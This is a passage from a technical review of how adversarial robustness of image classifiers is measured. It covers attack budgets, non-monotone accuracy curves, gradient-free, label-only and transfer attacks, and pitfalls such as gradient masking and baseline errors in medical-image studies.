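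Before printing, ResNet-20 misclassified all 500 perturbed blank bubbles at every budget. After printing and scanning, its accuracy was 96.2% at 16/255, 99.6% at 32/255, 80.4% at 64/255 and 0% at 255/255. The increase from 16/255 to 32/255 is a difference of 17 bubbles.

The printer prints grey as patterns of black dots, and the denoiser blurs the scan, so the perturbation that reached the classifier was not the one the attack had computed. Zero gradients cannot be the cause of the failure, because the attack had already worked on the digital images. Even the linear SVM classified more printed blanks correctly with a perturbation of 4/255 (98.4%) than with none (84.8%), although the same budget had made it misclassify every digital blank.

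### Checks that expose a failed search

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against budget and extending the plot until accuracy reaches zero. The full range matters because, in the ballot results, an evaluator who stopped at 64/255 would see VGG-16's accuracy fall smoothly to zero and miss the attack's failure at 255/255.

The recommended test of running an attack with no perturbation limit exposes these failures most clearly. A budget of 255/255 allows any valid image, so accuracy should be zero. With cross-entropy loss on ResNet-20, all three attacks failed this test, leaving accuracy at 64.4% under APGD, 48.0% under FGSM and 16.6% under PGD.

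On a ResNet-20 trained without the borderline marks, APGD and PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 100% at every budget, while FGSM reduced it to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* treats a one-step attack that beats a many-step attack as a sign that the longer search got stuck. But every bubble in the zero-gradient test on this network had a zero gradient at the first step, which should have stopped FGSM too. Mahmood and colleagues do not explain how FGSM found a direction.

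Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of steps to see whether success increases, and trying at least ten random starting points. Doubling the steps can show that the search stopped too early, but it can't help an attack whose gradient is exactly zero, because the image never changes. Random starts may help, though Mahmood and colleagues warn that the gradient can become zero again after the first step.

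They also recommend finding the smallest successful budget for each input, using a binary search to save time. The search repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range, moving lower after a success and higher after a failure. This works well if success at one budget guarantees success at every larger one. If the attack sometimes fails at larger budgets, the search can discard the range that contains the answer. For example, if an attack succeeds at 8/255 but fails at 16/255, a search that tests 16/255 first will then try only larger budgets and never reach 8/255. Testing budgets from smallest to largest avoids this mistake but takes more runs.

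### Carrying successes forward

An evaluator can fix a non-monotone curve by saving every successful perturbation. A perturbation that fits a smaller budget also fits every larger one, so a success at 8/255 also counts at 16/255, even if the attack fails when rerun at the larger budget. The table gives an invented example with four images.

| Image | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
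|---|---|---|---|
| A | Error | Error | Correct |
| B | Correct | Error | Correct |
| C | Correct | Correct | Error |
| D | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Accuracy from separate runs | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Accuracy with successes carried forward | 75% | 50% | 25% |

In the separate runs, accuracy rises from 50% to 75% at the largest budget because the attack no longer succeeds on images A and B. The perturbations found for them at smaller budgets are still valid, so the correct accuracy at 16/255 is at most 25%. The evaluator should also record the size of each perturbation, because an attack with a budget of 16/255 may return one that fits within 8/255.

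At each budget, Friedewald and colleagues keep the perturbation with the highest loss among those found at that budget or any smaller one. They call this "attack bookkeeping, not post hoc curve smoothing". Unlike points on a smoothed curve, each error in the corrected curve comes from a real perturbation that someone could check.

They also show the raw results. Their classifier simulates a small quantum computer and detects tampering with measurements from a power grid. They trained four versions of it ten times each and tracked PGD's loss on one example per trained model as the budget grew. For 35 of the 40 models, the loss never fell. For the other five, PGD did worse at some larger budget than at a smaller one, which the corrected curve alone would not show.

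Shirian and colleagues publish their raw curves without carrying successes at smaller caps over to larger ones, so the reversal on ViT-B/16 remains visible. They attribute such reversals to limited searching, not to the smaller set of perturbations being more dangerous. However, their main summary compares each capped attack with the uncapped one. On ViT-B/16, APGD with a cap of 4/255 succeeded on 67.25% of images, which is 106% of the uncapped rate but only 85% of the best rate at any cap. A weak uncapped search can therefore make it seem that a tight cap doesn't lower an attack's success rate.

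### What a monotone curve leaves open

Carrying successes forward guarantees a monotone curve, but the curve can still overstate accuracy under attack. For ResNet-20 under APGD with cross-entropy, the corrected accuracy would be 16.8% at every budget, although the logit-difference loss reduced accuracy to zero at 4/255. PGD's raw curve for the same network was already monotone because it stayed at 16.6%. In both cases, the attack never succeeded on some bubbles, so there were no successes to carry forward for them.

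An attack can pass the unlimited-budget check and still miss many errors. Gomes tested Feature Scatter, a published defence for CIFAR-10. Under PGD, accuracy fell from 67.5% at 8/255 to 61.5% at 16/255 and reached zero when the attack had no limit. But AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 39.0% at 8/255. Any perturbation allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so accuracy there was at most 39.0%, not the 61.5% measured with PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass all their checks.

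Even when accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, some of the counted errors may also be correct answers. Friedewald and colleagues perturbed both normal and tampered grid measurements but kept the original labels. Altering a normal measurement is itself tampering, so a detector that flags it is right but is scored as wrong. The labels are reliable only for measurements that had already been tampered with. The detector's accuracy fell steadily to 17.5% on these measurements and to 6.5% on the mixed set at the largest budget.

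The ranking of two models can depend on where an evaluator measures the perturbation. Friedewald and colleagues compared their detector with a version that lacked a module for shrinking inputs before the quantum circuit. When both faced the same changes to the grid measurements, average accuracy over the range of budgets was 39.5% with the module and 35.9% without it. They then attacked the version without the module using smaller budgets, so that the change reaching the circuit had the same upper limit in both models. That version's average accuracy rose to 53.9%, which reversed the ranking.

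## How gradient-free and transferred attacks change the relationship

Attacks that never use the target network's gradients avoid some of the failures in the previous section but introduce others. Score-based attacks use the logits or probabilities the network outputs for each submitted image. Label-only attacks use only the predicted class. Transfer attacks compute a perturbation on a different network, usually from that network's gradients, and apply it to the target.

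Their results also need careful reading, because most label-only attacks, unlike PGD, report the size of the smallest harmful perturbation they can find.

### Searching with scores

An attacker who can see scores can estimate the gradient by making small changes and recording what happens. If e_i is an image that equals 1 at pixel value i and 0 elsewhere, and h is a small number, then

∂m/∂x_i ≈ (m(x + h·e_i) − m(x)) / h.

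Each image submitted to the network counts as one query. A full estimate takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,529 for a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side, and a PGD-style attack needs a new estimate at every step. Practical versions use fewer queries by measuring changes along random directions or by searching a space with fewer dimensions. All of these methods rely on the score being smooth enough that the effect of a tiny change indicates the effect of a larger one. If the score is flat near the image, the estimated gradient is zero, like the true gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that gradient masking also affects these attacks.

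Square Attack, described in the first section, does not estimate gradients. Apart from clipping, it keeps every pixel change at −ε or +ε throughout the search. This design follows from the Square Attack paper's observation that successful L-infinity perturbations usually have nearly every pixel at its limit.

An attack that always uses the full budget can succeed at one budget and fail at a larger one. On the one-pixel network from the first section, a search restricted to the ends of the range succeeds at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.5 it fails, as FGSM does, because it can try only the pixel values 0.7 and 0 (after clipping), and the network classifies both correctly.

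*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) reports a similar reversal on a real network. Against an Inception-v3 classifier for CIFAR-10, Square Attack fooled 95.5% of 200 images at 6/255, 94.5% at 12/255, 92.5% at 18/255 and 89.5% at 24/255. At least 12 images that it fooled at the smallest budget therefore escaped at the largest. The paper's own method, QuEry Attack, keeps 70 candidate images at a time and combines parts of the best ones. It fooled all 200 images at 24/255, so every image had a misclassified version within that budget, and Square Attack failed to find some of them. The paper does not explain the decline, and on a ResNet-50 Square Attack's success rate rose from 87% to 92% over the same range.

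Square Attack can run on any network, but its mathematical guarantee requires smoothness. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a simplified random search on a smooth function reaches points where the gradient is close to zero, with a bound that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps. The proof excludes ReLU networks, and one of its conditions does not directly hold for the L-infinity version of the attack. A point with zero gradient also need not be misclassified. If gradient masking has made the score completely flat around an image, the image satisfies the guarantee before the search begins.

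### Searching with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the predicted label can't tell whether a perturbation is bringing the image closer to misclassification until the label changes. A label-only attack therefore usually starts from an image the network already misclassifies, such as a very noisy version of the original, and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

Most of these attacks begin with a binary search for the boundary on the line between the two images. Ten tests locate the crossing point to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then searches for a direction in which the boundary is closer.

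*Less is More* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how labels can guide that search. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from the original image to the nearest error in that direction. The label jumps from right to wrong, but g can change gradually as θ changes, so an attacker can estimate its gradient. The label-only attacks HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT work this way. A third attack, RayS, does not estimate the gradient and instead searches through changes to whole groups of pixels.

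The attack in *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2021) also uses no queries to estimate gradients, but it assumes that the boundary is locally flat. Starting from a boundary point at a distance d from the original image, it picks a random direction perpendicular to the line joining the two points. In the plane defined by that line and direction, it tries points on the circle whose diameter is the segment between the two points. A point on the circle at an angle θ from the line is d·cos θ from the original, so turning by 30° shortens the perturbation by 13%.

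If the boundary is straight within the plane, its closest point to the original lies on this circle. Every point on the arc between the starting point and a misclassified point is then also misclassified, so a binary search over the angle finds that closest point.

*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) presents DACES, an attack that makes no assumption about the boundary's shape. DACES draws 23 random perturbations at a time and ranks them by size, with a penalty for any known to leave the label correct. It then draws the next set around the best-ranked ones. Unlike most label-only attacks, DACES starts at the original image and widens its search until some perturbation causes an error.

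These searches are slow on large images, so many attacks search only coarse patterns. One version of DACES searches 768 values and enlarges the result to cover a photograph with 150,528. This restriction can exclude the closest misclassified image, but it often helps when queries are limited. After 1,000 queries on ImageNet photographs, SurFree's average L2 distance was 17.2 when it drew directions pixel by pixel and 10.2 when it built them from simple wave patterns in small blocks.

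### Success as a distribution of sizes

A label-only attack gives each image i a distance d_i, the size of the smallest harmful perturbation it found. To draw a success curve, an evaluator counts the images whose distance is within each budget:

S(ε) = (number of images with d_i ≤ ε) / (number of images).

This cumulative distribution cannot fall as ε grows, however poor the attack, and the same is true of the other minimum-norm curves in the first section. It would rise even if enlarging a successful perturbation made the network return to the correct label, so the rise is not evidence that larger perturbations do more harm.

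The distances also depend on how many queries the attacker makes, so success is a function S(ε, K), where K is the query limit. Maho and colleagues list the L2 distances that SurFree reached on three ImageNet photographs, chosen as easy, medium and difficult cases. The last two rows give the number of photographs on which SurFree succeeded within a given budget.

| Photograph | 100 queries | 500 queries | 1,000 queries |
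|---|---|---|---|
| Chickadee | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| King penguin | 14.9 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| Warthog | 21.9 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Fooled within a budget of 10 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Fooled within a budget of 15 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Raising the perturbation budget or the query limit can add successes but never remove them, because the attack keeps the best perturbation it has found. With a budget of 15, the attack fails on the warthog image after 500 queries but succeeds within 1,000, although the network has not changed. A longer search may therefore be enough to cause a misclassification on an image that seemed to need a larger perturbation.

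In the full test of 350 photographs, SurFree caused 23% to be misclassified within an L2 budget of 5 after 500 queries, 31% after 1,000 and 50% after 2,000. Doubling the budget to 10 at 500 queries raised success to 44%, a slightly smaller gain than from quadrupling the queries.

The query limit can also change which attack looks strongest. SurFree had the highest success rate of four attacks at each budget tested with up to 2,000 queries. After 10,000 queries, however, QEBA, an attack that estimates gradients from labels, had a smaller average distance than SurFree (2.09 versus 2.72).

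### When a line crosses the boundary more than once

Binary search is guaranteed to find the nearest error on a line only if the label changes once along it. Suppose the original image is at 0, the misclassified starting image is at 1, and the network misclassifies images between 0.2 and 0.3 and from 0.7 onwards. The search tests 0.5, finds the correct label and discards everything below it. It then converges on 0.7, a perturbation 3.5 times as large as necessary. Further steps only locate 0.7 more precisely. Testing the line at intervals of 0.05 would have found the closer error with 20 queries.

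Catastrophic overfitting creates gaps of this kind. A binary search that starts from a misclassified image further along the FGSM direction could miss the closer errors, just as FGSM training did.

SurFree's search over angles can fail in the same way if the boundary bends enough for the arc to leave the error region and re-enter it. Attacks that estimate a gradient at the boundary need smoothness only in the small neighbourhood they sample, but they can still settle on a distant part of the boundary. Maho and colleagues observed that QEBA often keeps the wrong label it started with. After 1,000 queries on the chickadee, QEBA's best image was still labelled "stingray" at a distance of 20.8, whereas SurFree had found an image labelled as another bird at 0.9.

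Geometric assumptions also fail on some networks more than others. Duwe and colleagues tried CGBA, a label-only attack that searches along a semicircle, but it failed in most cases, so they used its second version, CGBA-H. The attack's designers had developed two versions because the first does worse when the boundary curves strongly.

### An MNIST network that only looked robust to L2 attacks

Gradient-free attacks had their clearest advantage on an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Two studies attacked it with L2 perturbations.

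Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) compared many kinds of attack in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. The most successful was the Boundary Attack, an early label-only method that starts from a misclassified image and takes random steps towards the original. They also ran BIM, another name for PGD, with both exact gradients and gradients estimated from scores.

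The other study, *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019), used the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear within each of its pieces. Finding the misclassified input closest to the original image within one piece is therefore a standard convex optimisation problem, which the attack solves approximately. The attack then samples a random point near the closest misclassified input found so far and moves to the piece containing that point. The researchers call the method gradient-free because it does not follow a gradient downhill from the original image, but it requires the network's weights.

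The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5. Both studies used the same trained network but may have used different test images.

| Attack | Information used | Study | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | Gradients | Croce and colleagues | 88.6% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | Gradients | Croce and colleagues | 74.8% |
| BIM | Gradients | Schott and colleagues | 88% |
| BIM, estimated gradients | Scores | Schott and colleagues | 88% |
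| Transfer | Other networks' gradients | Schott and colleagues | 94% |
| Boundary Attack | Labels | Schott and colleagues | 37% |
| Linear-piece attack | Weights | Croce and colleagues | 25.8% |

BIM did no better with estimated gradients than with exact ones, so an attack that uses only the model's scores can still fail because of misleading gradients. The Boundary Attack used less information than either version of BIM and did far better.

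The gap was widest at a budget of 2.0, where accuracy was 3.2% under the linear-piece attack and 53.6% under the best gradient attack. At 3.0, PGD reduced accuracy to 6.4% with 10,000 starts but only to 65.8% with one. Accuracy falls under every attack as the budget grows, but the attacks give very different estimates of how large a perturbation the network can withstand. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median L2 distance above 5, compared with 1.4 from the Boundary Attack.

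One possible cause is that the network learned something close to rounding. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schott and colleagues found that a network that rounds each pixel to black or white had the same median L-infinity distance, 0.34, as Mądry and colleagues' network. Exact rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. If training produced a softer version of it, gradients near the original image would be of little use for finding errors that require large changes to a few pixels. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

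The advantage mostly disappeared on other networks. On an ordinary MNIST network, Schott and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 13% under BIM and 21% under the Boundary Attack, again at an L2 budget of 1.5. Choosing the best attack for each image lowered robust accuracy to 8%, so different attacks were best on different images. On an MNIST network trained against L2 perturbations and tested at an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 10,000 starts lowered robust accuracy to 36.6%, further than the linear-piece attack, which lowered it to 41.6%.

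On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found little difference between their linear-piece method and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to minimise the perturbation's size. At an L2 budget of 1.0, both reduced the accuracy of a network trained against L-infinity perturbations to 22.8%. Carlini–Wagner was faster, taking 55 hours to attack 500 images, while the linear-piece method took 150.

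Gradient-free methods help most when gradients near the original image are misleading. In these tests, that happened when the attack used a different norm from the one used in training, mainly on MNIST. When gradients are informative, attacks that use them usually do as well or better with less computation.

### Square Attack in AutoAttack and the 2026 label-only tests

Comparisons between Square Attack and gradient attacks also depend on how well the gradient attack works. *Square Attack* reports that its method can beat gradient attacks on standard benchmarks, while *Back in Black* (2021) describes the method's success rate as similar to PGD's on MNIST and CIFAR-10. AutoAttack includes Square Attack alongside three gradient-based attacks.

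On the robust networks that Melamed and colleagues tested, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did, without using Square Attack. A better gradient attack could therefore find any errors that only Square Attack had caught, which suggests that gradient-free search adds little when gradients are informative. Square Attack is still useful, because its main purpose in AutoAttack is to guard against gradient masking.

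Duwe and colleagues compared five label-only attacks on 200 images per network, allowing each attack 30,000 queries. They scored each attack by combining the size of its best perturbation at every stage of the run, so lower is better. The table shows the scores, in thousands, for three of the attacks on ImageNet classifiers. ViT is a vision transformer, a design that does not rely on convolutions. The last column is for an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

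| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Robust ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACES | 108 | 90 | 214 | 170 |
| HopSkipJump | 123 | 85 | 218 | 244 |
| CGBA-H | 378 | 79 | 103 | 287 |

CGBA-H was the best of the five attacks on VGG-16 and ViT but the worst on the ordinary ResNet-50. DACES had the best average over the seven ImageNet networks but not over the four CIFAR-100 networks. An evaluator who used only one of these attacks could therefore conclude that a network is robust when the attack is just poorly suited to it.

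Even several attacks together can overestimate the distance to the boundary. When Duwe and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet image, the average L2 distance was 1.44, but it rose to 2.26 when they left out DACES. The other four attacks together therefore overestimated the average distance by at least half, even with 30,000 queries each.

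The study includes no gradient attack, but earlier results give a rough comparison for ordinary ImageNet networks. QEBA's average distance of 2.09 after 10,000 queries is a root-mean-square change of about 1.4 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale. Szymkowiak and colleagues' first DeepFool steps were typically less than a tenth of that size, and a few steps were usually enough to cause an error. The networks and images differ, and a few difficult photographs can raise an average, but gradient attacks appear to find much closer errors with far less searching.

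### Transferred perturbations and a flat curve

A transfer curve measures attack success if the attacker computes a new perturbation on the source network for each budget. Schott and colleagues instead computed one perturbation and searched for the smallest multiple of it that fooled the target, which tests a fixed direction.

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, found that perturbation size had almost no effect on the success of transferred attacks on medical images. They attacked seven networks with images of tissue, skin, eyes and chests at separate L-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. The average success rate stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. They conclude that attack success and perturbation size measure largely separate things.

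A ceiling effect explains part of the result. Direct attacks on the transformers succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at every budget, which left almost no room for improvement. The ceiling effect cannot fully explain the results of transferred attacks on convolutional networks, which still classified at least a fifth of the images correctly.

The attacks probably did use the larger budgets. Curl and colleagues report that image quality fell as the budget rose, so the perturbations grew.

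A more likely cause is that the success rate counts every image a network misclassifies after the perturbation, including images it would have misclassified anyway. The researchers used networks trained on ImageNet photographs and did not train them further on medical images. The tissue dataset has nine classes, and random guessing among nine equally common classes is wrong 89% of the time, even without an attack. The study does not report accuracy on unaltered images, so readers cannot subtract these errors from the success rate.

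The similar success rates across attacks also suggest a high error rate before any perturbation. Six quite different methods transferred with average success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. The seventh reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from every network of the same type, which would include the target. The perturbations did have some effect, since direct attacks on convolutional networks succeeded on 93% to 94% of images. A test with a budget of zero would show how much of the error in the flat curve occurs without any perturbation.

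Lapid and colleagues avoided this problem by using only ImageNet photographs that both the source and the target network classified correctly. They tested 200 such images for each pair of networks, and transfer success rose steeply with the perturbation budget.

| Source and target | 6/255 | 12/255 | 18/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair with the highest transfer | 28.5% | 61.5% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
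| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 12.5% | 30.0% | 46.5% | 59.0% |

The rise may reflect visible noise more than weaknesses the networks share. QuEry Attack begins with random vertical stripes, and at 24/255 its median query count was 1 on all three ImageNet networks. At least half of its successful images at that budget were therefore probably the original photograph plus random stripes, which the attack had not yet adapted to the source network. At 6/255, the median was between 77 and 276 queries, so the search had shaped most of the perturbations.

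### What success without gradients implies about linearity

A gradient-free attack can succeed on a linear classifier, so its success is not evidence of nonlinearity. For a linear classifier with two classes and no clipping, switching a patch of pixels changes the margin by the same amount regardless of the other pixels' values. Square Attack can therefore keep every switch that lowers the margin without getting stuck. The boundary is also flat, as SurFree assumes, and a perturbation transfers easily to another linear classifier with similar weights.

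The result is more informative when a gradient-free attack succeeds and gradient attacks fail. Rounding in the cross-entropy gradient can cause this even in a linear classifier, but it is unlikely to explain the MNIST result, because DeepFool works with the logits directly and also failed. At an L2 budget of 2.0, the MNIST network's accuracy was 91.8% under DeepFool and 3.2% under the linear-piece attack. On a linear classifier without clipping, DeepFool would have found the nearest boundary in one step. Clipping may account for some of the difference, because most MNIST pixels start at black or white, but a gap this large is strong evidence that the network's response is not linear over that distance.

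The same network can still be linear over sizeable regions elsewhere. In networks trained on traffic signs, Croce and colleagues found linear regions that each contained two clearly different images, both on the decision boundary. Gradients can therefore be exact near a misclassified image but misleading at the original image.

Label-only attacks reveal even less about linearity, because they depend only on where the decision boundary lies. Suppose two networks each separate two classes, one with the margin w·x + b and the other with (w·x + b)³. The first margin is linear and the second is strongly curved, but they always have the same sign, so the networks give every image the same label. With the same random choices, a label-only attack would send both networks the same queries and find the same perturbations.
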